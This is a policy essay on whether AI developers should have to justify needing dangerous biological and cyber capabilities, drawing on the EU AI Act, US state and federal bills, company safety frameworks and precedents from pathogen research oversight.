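# Should AI developers have to justify the need for dangerous capabilities?

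## What it would mean to justify a dangerous capability

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test their models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems. When a test finds one, the usual next question is whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. A duty to justify would also require developers to show that the capability is needed. Before building a dangerous capability, or keeping one that appeared unexpectedly, they would have to show what it is for and why a less dangerous model could not do the same job.

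Two other fields already use a similar idea. US agencies that fund research on viruses have debated for more than a decade which experiments are worth their risk, and European data protection law requires organisations to decide what they want personal data for before collecting it. Applying the idea to AI is difficult, mostly because the most capable models can do many things that nobody chose in advance.

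### Disclosing, managing and justifying

A duty to justify a dangerous capability requires a developer to show why it needs that capability. It is easily confused with a duty to disclose, which requires the developer to tell others what its model can do, and a duty to manage risk, which requires it to show that its safeguards keep the chance of harm acceptably low.

AI developers already produce documents that serve disclosure and risk management. Anthropic's system card (a long report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview assesses what the model can do and reports safety evaluations, including tests of its cybersecurity skills. Such disclosure is incomplete, since test scores give only partial information about a model. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on the governance of biology models, points out that secret or state-controlled training data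 can leave outsiders unsure what a model can do.

Rules for biological research come closer to imposing all three duties. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires scientists who want federal money to attest in writing whether their work falls into a dangerous category. For borderline projects, they must also write a safeguards plan and an assessment of risks against benefits. That assessment comes closest to a justification, but showing that an experiment has benefits doesn't show that it is needed, because a safer experiment might deliver the same benefits.

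A company could satisfy the duty to manage risk and still fail the duty to justify. Suppose it trains a model on genomes to help doctors judge which mutations in human genes cause disease. Its engineers download every public genome they can find, including those of viruses that infect people, and the finished model turns out to be good at predicting how genetic changes would affect those viruses. The company reports this, keeps the model on its own servers, admits only hospitals it has vetted, blocks questions about viruses, and hires outside testers, who fail to get anything harmful out of the model. The company has been careful, but it has not shown a need for the capability. Doctors reading a patient's genes have no use for it, and the model has it only because the virus data came with the download.

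Let R be the expected harm that remains after safeguards, T the most harm a regulator will tolerate, and B the extra benefit the capability brings over the best version of the model without it. The duty to manage risk requires the developer to show that R is below T, while the duty to justify requires showing that B is larger than R. The hospital model has a small R, perhaps far below T, but its B is roughly zero. The reverse can happen too. A virus model that vaccine designers badly need, stored on an unsecured server, has a large B and an R well above T.

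Someone might fairly object that if R really is tolerable, B is only the developer's concern. The strength of that objection depends on how far one trusts the estimate of R. Thieves can steal a model, users can get past its filters, and testers can miss problems. If the developer leaves a capability out, it cannot leak, even if the safeguards are weaker than everyone thought. How much weight this deserves depends on what would be lost by leaving the capability out, which varies a lot between capabilities.

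### Where dangerous abilities come from

A general-purpose model is an AI model that learns from broad data and can do many tasks its developer didn't individually choose. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Training starts with a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developer feeds in text with the next word hidden, the model predicts that word, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely next time. After an enormous number of repetitions, the parameters encode a good deal of grammar, facts and methods, because these help predict the next word. Developers then train the model further, often on tasks whose results a computer can check, like writing a program that passes a set of tests.

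The same process works on DNA, where it is easier to see. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model that learned to predict the next letter of a genome from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA in which nobody had marked the genes for it. Yet when the researchers altered the short signal that shows where a gene begins, the likelihood that the model assigned to the sequence changed sharply. They could therefore spot harmful mutations by comparing the likelihoods of the normal and mutated sequences and treating a large drop as a warning. This produced useful predictions about human disease, though they had never trained the model on that task.

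Dangerous capabilities can emerge from general training. Claude Mythos Preview is very good at breaking into software, but according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks. The skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. A developer may therefore have a dangerous capability without having decided to build one, which makes it hard to apply a duty that begins with explaining the capability's purpose.

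How dangerous a capability is depends partly on the size of the harm and partly on uplift, which is how much the model improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools they have. A model that recites a virology textbook gives little uplift to anyone who can borrow the textbook, but one that spots the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure might give a lot. A model's uplift can shrink when equally capable models become freely available. The US government takes the biological risk seriously. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could open new ways for malicious actors to make harmful pathogens, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

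Most of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both good and bad ends. This is because defending against something usually requires knowing how it works, and an attacker wants the same knowledge. A security engineer looking for a flaw to repair does much the same work as a criminal looking for one to exploit.

The mix of good and bad uses differs between abilities. The cyber chapter of Anthropic's system card, reposted as *Section 3*, classifies finding vulnerabilities as "dual use", with frequent harmless uses. It classifies developing exploits as "high risk dual use", with some harmless uses but more potential for serious damage. A developer could therefore have a good reason for the first ability and a much weaker one for the second.

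### A biology model and a hacking model

The first example is a biology model that its developer could train with or without data on viruses that infect humans, and models of both kinds exist.

Brixi and colleagues at the Arc Institute, a research institute in California, trained the genome model Evo 2 without data from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. They then tested the effect of the omission. The model predicted the sequences of these viruses poorly, and its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses function.

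The model remained useful for many other purposes. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a follow-up from 2026, describes other groups using it to study the genetics of Alzheimer's disease and of farm animals. Arc's own researchers used it to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of 285 designs worked in the laboratory. When testers tried to get the model to produce proteins from disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random".

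Leaving data out of training weakens the model a developer releases, but it can't guarantee that nobody will later train the missing skill back in. Arc has released Evo 2 openly, and the researchers produced the bacteriophages after training it further on thousands of similar genomes.

In *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, Pan, He and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model called LucaVirus on 15.7 million viral sequences because, they argue, leaving viruses out of other models has created a "safety-driven blind spot" for virologists. LucaVirus helps find unknown viruses, predicts how viral proteins may evolve and picks out candidate antibodies against emerging diseases. Several of these uses bear directly on preparing for pandemics. The team chose a design suited to analysing sequences rather than writing new ones, citing biosecurity as one reason. Any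 serious test of need would have to take into account that developers can narrow a dangerous capability in this way without giving up the whole subject.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) treats training data as an essential input to a model's capabilities and proposes five tiers of control for pathogen data. More than 100 researchers have endorsed limits of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), though the proposal would restrict only a narrow range of data and leave most biological data open.

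The other case is a general-purpose model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave organisations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure critical software. The aim was to let defenders repair their own code before this model, or a similar one, became widely available.

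Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes two skills that this sort of hacking requires: finding a weakness and writing an exploit, which is the input or program that lets an attacker use the weakness. Writing from Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say the second skill worried them most. The model could turn flaws into working pieces of an attack and then join the pieces into a complete one, which they give as a main reason for the restricted release.

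Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model and found it more capable than earlier ones. When testers directed it to attack and gave it network access, it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner exercises.

Anthropic did not intend the restriction to last. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported at the time that the company eventually wanted to let users deploy models of this class at scale, for general purposes as well as security work. Project Glasswing has since grown to include three tiers of access and newer models. So the company's first stated purpose for releasing the model, protecting critical software, was always narrower than the use it intended for such models.

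The two cases differ in where a developer could step in. The makers of Evo 2 could choose not to train on a specific set of files. As far as anyone has described, Anthropic had no such files for Mythos Preview, because the hacking skill grew out of the same training that made the model a good programmer. Why a biology model needs data on human viruses is a fairly clear question, but asking why a programming model needs to be able to hack may come close to asking why it needs to be so good at programming.

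### Two precedents for the duty

Research on dangerous pathogens offers one precedent. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine laboratory work (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025, *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*), and the dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous.

American rules on gain-of-function research grew out of a dispute over bird flu. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), two H5N1 avian influenza projects funded by the National Institutes of Health set off a public argument in 2011 about accidental release and whether publishing the results was wise. In October 2014, after that argument and some unrelated safety lapses in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for selected experiments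 on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses. A shorter CRS briefing (2025) says the pause affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions, though the longer report could not establish with certainty which ones had stopped. A review framework replaced the pause in 2017, but only the Department of Health and Human Services implemented it. A broader policy, issued in May 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but never took hold. On May 5, 2025, according to the CRS's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the White House issued an executive order directing its science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The replacement, issued in July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and allows funding for borderline projects only after independent review.

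Much of this debate has been about whether the experiments are needed. Supporters say that scientists must study how viruses could change so that vaccines are ready. Critics reply that the experiments have not led to vaccines or treatments, and that scientists could learn as much from other methods, such as computer modelling. But computer models of biology now raise a similar worry.

The precedent has limits. US policy on these experiments works mainly through federal grants and does not cover most privately funded research, but private money pays for most frontier AI. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign institution or person on the government's list of concern takes part. An American laboratory could therefore train a version of Evo 2 on human viruses without breaching the ban, though the policy does set up a group of agencies to monitor work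 that combines AI and biology.

The other precedent is purpose limitation in data protection law. An organisation that collects personal data for a stated purpose may not then use them for an incompatible one. The rule appeared in the Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981 and the European Union's directive of 1995, and is now in Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It protects people from what others might do with their information after they hand it over. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give the example of psychiatric patients who volunteer recordings of their speech so that researchers can build a model that detects depression. Many consent because better diagnosis is a good cause. An insurer or a firm that screens job applicants then gets hold of the model and uses it against people with the same illness. Mühlhoff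 and Ruschemeier want to tie trained models to the purpose the data were collected for, partly because the existing regulation does not cover anonymous data and a trained model may count as anonymous.

Pathogen review mostly bites before the work begins, while purpose limitation keeps its hold afterwards, when someone finds a new use for what already exists. A duty to justify would need some of each. Its parts, in the order in which they operate, are these:

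1. The trigger is the condition that brings a project or model under the duty. It could be a choice of training data, such as including human viruses, or a capability threshold, meaning a defined level of a dangerous ability at which extra safeguards or review become due.
2. The developer then states a purpose, specific enough for someone else to check. "Helping the maintainers of critical software find and repair flaws" would do. "Advancing science" would not.
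3. Next comes the necessity test, the question whether the developer could reach the same end in a less dangerous way. For the hacking model, that might mean asking whether a version that finds flaws but is poor at exploiting them would serve defenders nearly as well.
4. If no safer route will do, the benefits still have to outweigh the risks that remain. A capability can be the only way to reach some end that is not worth the danger.
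5. A reviewer examines the case and decides. This could be the developer's own staff, an outside panel or a government agency, and the choice affects how much the reviewer can see and how freely it can refuse.
6. The burden of proof settles who must produce the evidence and who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The first half applies from the start. The second matters only once the reviewer has looked at everything and still cannot tell, which, for a capability that nobody has yet misused, may be most of the time.

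## What AI developers must show today

No published rule in the European Union or the United States makes the developer of a general-purpose model show that it needs a dangerous capability. Developers do have to show a good deal about risk, and some rules also make them list a model's intended uses. One bill in Congress would require a model's benefits to be weighed against its dangers. The closest thing to a test of need is in the EU's AI Act, but it applies to police forces that want to scan faces in public, not to companies that build large models.

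### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model (roughly, the company that puts the model on the market). The provider must write technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation must list the model's intended tasks, describe the training data and give reasons for the main design choices.

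The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train has such risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

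The list of intended tasks is a little like the stated purpose in a duty to justify. But a developer could list "answering questions, writing software and summarising documents", and the Act doesn't require it to show that hacking ability helps with any of them. The reasons for design choices come closer to a justification. A company that trained a large general-purpose model on the genomes of human viruses might have to explain why it chose that data, but the Act doesn't make release depend on the quality of the explanation.

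The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers how a provider decides whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

A signatory first writes a safety framework, which it shares with the AI Office. The framework defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These tiers are based mostly on what a model can do, and at least one must be beyond what the current model has reached. The company then works out which tier the model has reached, adds a safety margin for what its tests may have missed, and judges whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If they are, it may go ahead. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back, and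 then repeat the assessment.

The company sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release. In it, the company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, and how it made the decision.

The "justification" in the Code concerns the level of risk. The company chooses the tolerable level T, defends that choice, and shows that the remaining harm R falls below T. It doesn't have to show any benefits. A company like the hospital-model developer, whose model has a useless virus skill behind strong safeguards, could therefore write an acceptable report. The Code mentions filtering training data as one possible safeguard, but a company that prefers to train on everything and block dangerous questions afterwards doesn't have to explain why it didn't filter.

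### The test for live face recognition

The same Act treats police use of live face recognition very differently. These systems compare the faces of people walking through a public place with a list of wanted or missing people, while they are walking through it. The Act prohibits police from using them in public unless the use is "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes:

1. finding specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
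2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
3. finding or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, which must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Suppose a child has disappeared and the police think the kidnapper will take her through a particular railway station. Before they can switch on the cameras there, their country must have a national law that permits this use, since the Act lets each member state refuse. The police force must also have assessed how the system affects people's fundamental rights and registered the system in an EU database. It must then send a reasoned request to a judge or an independent authority, whose decision is binding.

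The judge may approve the use only if objective evidence or clear indications show that it is necessary and proportionate. In EU law, strict necessity generally means that no less intrusive method would achieve the aim about as well. If officers could find the girl about as well by watching the station's two exits with a photograph, the judge should refuse the request. The judge must also weigh how serious and how likely the harm would be without the system against the effect on everyone whose face the cameras would scan. Permission covers only the period, area and people that the search strictly requires. It might allow the police to look for the girl and her suspected kidnapper at that station until midnight, but not to check passengers against a list of people with unpaid fines.

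In urgent cases, the police may start without permission, but they must ask for it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they have to stop immediately and delete the data and the results.

This EU rule contains all six parts of a duty to justify. Any live use by police in public triggers it. The list of permitted purposes is closed, the test of necessity is strict, and the judge weighs harms on both sides. The reviewer is independent of the police, who must produce the evidence and are refused permission if it isn't persuasive. It is unclear whether judges will apply the test strictly, and a judge who hears only from the police may find it hard to refuse. Still, the rule shows that the EU is willing to write a demanding test of need into AI law.

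The test is easier to apply than one for a general-purpose model would be, because the judge considers a particular child and a particular station. It also applies to the user. The prohibition covers *using* live face recognition for policing, so a company can build such a system and offer it for sale without showing that anyone needs it. Extending the test to AI developers would mean applying it earlier, when the future uses are mostly unknown.

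### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws about frontier models, which are roughly the most capable general-purpose models. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its core requirement, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, is that large developers publish a framework explaining how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law counts harm as catastrophic if it involves more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The framework must also cover independent assessments, internal governance and the security of unreleased models.

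A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a shorter report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers add a summary of their risk assessments. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which matters because a model can be dangerous before any customer sees it.

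California lets each developer set its own thresholds for how much risk is too much, and the state can fine it up to a million dollars for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. If a company wrote that it would release a model with strong hacking skills once its filters passed a certain test, and they did, it would have complied. The law doesn't require anyone to assess whether customers needed the hacking skills.

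New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's law closely but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature originally passed a tougher version that would have forbidden developers to release a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the final law dropped that ban. The word "unreasonable" might have allowed some discussion of benefits and alternatives, since lawyers often judge whether a risk was reasonable by asking what the person gained from it and how burdensome a precaution would have been.

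The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from the Office of Representative Trahan, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes. It does so in a passage about transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which are duties to disclose and to manage risk. Other governments have taken the same approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, even as political enthusiasm for regulating AI has faded.

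### Federal approval without published criteria

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, and the federal government does not formally license them. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a voluntary framework for developers. One of its clauses states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

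*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the events that followed, which looked a lot like licensing. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans for the model and what it could do. At the government's request, OpenAI then released the model only to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open access to everyone. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework and chose not to publish it.

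The Center for American Progress is a progressive think tank critical of this administration, although it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But others describe the practice similarly. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

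It isn't even clear who decides. In August a group of senators asked the administration which legal powers it meant to use, and which agencies and officials were responsible for judging models (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They listed the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the National Security Council among the candidates. In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

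A developer in this position shows officials its plans and its model before launch, and they may ask it to wait or to admit fewer customers. Perhaps they also ask what a capability is for. GPT-5.6 went first to selected partners, which suggests that someone considered who should have it first. But without published criteria, a company can't know which arguments would persuade officials, and outsiders can't check whether need affected the decision. An official could instead hold a model back because the company had annoyed the president, which is one of the think tank's main worries.

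### Three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress is considering three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who does the testing and how much a developer has to prove before it can proceed.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
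|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a developer needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

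Only the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is known to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. The bill's July 2026 text would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

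The FRONTIER definition requires V, the benefit of the whole model, to be larger than R. This resembles a duty to justify, but such a duty compares R with B, the extra benefit of the dangerous capability alone.

A general-purpose model might bring 1,000 units of benefit by helping people write, program and study, while its skill at building cyberattacks adds 5 units of benefit and 20 units of expected harm. (These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure benefits and harms this neatly.) The model passes the FRONTIER test because its total benefit of 1,005 exceeds its expected harm of 20. It fails the duty to justify because the cyberattack skill does more harm than good, so the world would be better off with a version that lacked it. A successful general-purpose model does so many useful things that its total benefits could outweigh the harm from almost any single capability that isn't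 worth having.

The bill leaves some room for a stricter reading. Each verification organisation would propose its own methods and benchmarks, and the regulator would have to find them adequate before granting a licence. An organisation could propose comparing each model with a safer version of that model. But the July text doesn't require this, and developers choose which organisation to hire, so one that demanded more than its competitors might get little business. The bill's rules on conflicts of interest and independence from the industry are meant to limit this problem.

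According to the Office of Representative Trahan, every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, before or when it deploys the model. The July text requires large developers to publish a "justification" only when they make a significant change to their safety framework, so a company would not have to explain why its model has hacking skills, for example.

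FRONTIER also leaves much of the burden with the government. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, so if the evidence were inconclusive, the model would stay on the market. This is the opposite of the rule for police cameras, and it differs even more from the academic proposal to treat AI as unlawful by default.

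The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties for catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a related draft, the Great American AI Act, which included a three-year ban on state laws on model development. Lawmakers seem to have moved away from that approach. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could probably still impose a duty to justify.

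The MONITOR Act is the most obvious place to put a test of need, because a licensing system already requires developers to ask for approval first. Schiff introduced it on December 3 and, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, promised oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. According to Hashim and colleagues, approval depends on how a model performs in its evaluations. A regulator can use those results to work out how dangerous a model is, but it would need evidence about users and their alternatives to know whether anyone needs the dangerous capabilities.

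The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in development, with government evaluators testing a model before the company used it, even internally. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model, and to keep humans overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. These powers could stop a capability from ever appearing, but a company that stayed within its limits wouldn't have to justify any particular skill it added. Most of the measures would take 18 months to begin, which is several generations of models at the current pace.

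Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said that companies building the most powerful systems should be able to "show they've done their homework" before those systems are widely used. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which quotes her, lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency among the main requirements. The homework she describes is about safety, but the sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text in November, so someone could suggest that developers also be asked why a capability is needed.

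Anthropic has meanwhile circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. If he is right, even a company that says it is very worried about catastrophic risk is proposing a weaker standard than a test of whether benefits exceed risks.

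### What the companies ask of themselves

California's law and the EU's Code both rely heavily on frameworks that developers write for themselves, so it matters what counts as a good reason to go ahead under those frameworks. All of them are based mainly on capability thresholds, but in places they also include benefits and the behaviour of rivals as factors.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. Staff don't have to explain in either report why OpenAI wants a capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. A model with a "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development.

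The framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a model with a High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser version of the same idea. It says that some safeguards do little good if only one company adopts them, and that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Google DeepMind is also the most open about benefits. When it introduced the framework in 2024, it wrote that its plan for a model that set off its early warning tests should consider the overall balance of benefits and risks. But the company is not required to assess the benefits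 of one capability separately, or to compare the model with a safer one.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't get the required safeguards ready in time. It now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and it commits to delaying development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If it believed it had fallen behind, it could therefore continue developing a model even if it thought that risk was significant.

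The argument about rivals has some merit. If criminals can already get the same help from someone else's model, one more model adds little harm, and a careful company that drops out may just leave the field to careless ones. But if defenders can also get the same help elsewhere, one more model adds less benefit too. The frameworks let a company count the reduced harm without counting the reduced benefit. Because California enforces the framework a company wrote, a developer that used such an exception as written would probably not be breaking the law.

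### A limit on how far AI may go

Hashim and colleagues report that on November 30, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". They want the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to move these limits over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

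A limit needs a measure. The one they suggest, which comes from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers give the model a long text and record the probability p that it assigned to each word that actually came next. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N words).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, which is about the same as guessing between ten equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5. Models that predict better have generally been more capable, so the laboratories could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their safeguards were ready.

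Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. He also thought it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A laboratory close to its limit could therefore keep improving its models this way without exceeding it.

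Kaplan's objections are to the measure, and the laboratories might find a better one. Even with a perfect measure, the proposal would only require companies to manage risk. To pass the next limit, a company would have to show that it could control the more capable model, but it would not have to say what the extra ability was for. A single score for a whole model couldn't help much with that question anyway. Virology makes up such a small share of all text that a model trained without any would have nearly the same perplexity as one trained on all of it.

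## Which capabilities would need a justification

A regulator that wanted developers to justify dangerous capabilities would first have to decide which capabilities count. If the definition is too narrow, dangerous projects go ahead without anyone asking whether they are needed. If it is too broad, developers spend time justifying harmless projects, and reviewers have less time for the dangerous ones.

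The regulator could list dangerous subjects, such as smallpox, or dangerous results, such as a virus that spreads more easily. It could also choose an easily measured proxy for danger, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. American policy on pathogen research has used the first two approaches, and mixtures of them, since 2012.

### From named pathogens to dangerous results

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) listed 15 agents and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola, smallpox and highly pathogenic bird flu. A project came under review if it involved one of them and produced, aimed to produce, or could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven effects, such as helping the agent spread.

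Scientists know which microbe they are working with, so they will rarely disagree about whether it is on a list. But a list covers only the threats people thought to include. The 2012 list included no coronaviruses, so it would not have covered an experiment to make one more contagious. Infection Control Today's *Report Identifies Characteristics of Microorganisms Most Likely to Cause a Global Pandemic* (2018) describes work by Johns Hopkins scholars, who objected that such lists reflect old weapons programmes, politics and recent outbreaks, and miss threats without a precedent. A list on its own would also catch harmless work, like developing a better test for anthrax. The 2012 policy avoided most of that by also requiring one of the seven effects.

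AI makes lists of known dangers easier to get around. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a test in which researchers used protein-design software to produce variants of dangerous proteins, and the screening didn't reliably detect them. Updated screening did much better, but protein-design software keeps improving too.

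In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a separate review based on a description of pathogens instead of a list, while the 2012 policy stayed in force. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defined a "potential pandemic pathogen" as one that could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and would probably make many of them seriously ill or kill them. Proposals needed this review if HHS's funding agencies reasonably anticipated that the research would create, transfer or use an enhanced version of such a pathogen. The framework excluded natural viruses, however dangerous, as well as disease surveillance and vaccine production.

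This description could cover an unknown virus, but only if it was both highly contagious and highly virulent. Covid kills a small share of the people it infects, but it has killed millions because it infected so many. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that government advisers later proposed extending review to pathogens with lower fatality rates.

The US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the two approaches. Its first category paired a much longer list of agents with nine outcomes. Its second covered any pathogen that researchers could reasonably expect to turn into a pandemic threat, including one that caused only moderate disease. That policy never took hold, and the U.S. Government replaced it in July 2026 with one that has no list of agents. The new policy covers any microorganism that can harm a living thing, and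 even those that spoil food or damage materials, if the research could lead to one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
2. weakening immunity to it or the protection that a vaccine gives;
3. helping it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it hardier, more contagious or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
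7. recreating an agent that has died out or been eradicated.

These are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The main change is that a second condition replaces the list. The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Without that condition, adapting a mild cold virus to infect mice would count, because it changes which species the virus infects. But someone now has to judge the possible consequences of every project, which leaves much more room for disagreement than checking a list.

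The 2012 policy covered disrupting immunity only if researchers did it "without clinical or agricultural justification", so a good reason could keep a project out of review altogether. The 2026 policy drops that phrase, but a footnote to its definition still calls for weighing the benefits for medical countermeasures against the potential harm. Considering benefits at this stage is risky because scientists make the first decision about whether their own work is covered. Similarly, if a good reason exempted an AI developer from a duty to justify, the developer would never have to show anyone that reason.

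### How likely the result has to be

The 2026 policy bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes, if the consequences could be serious enough. If the research "could potentially" have such an outcome, the government may fund it after an independent review.

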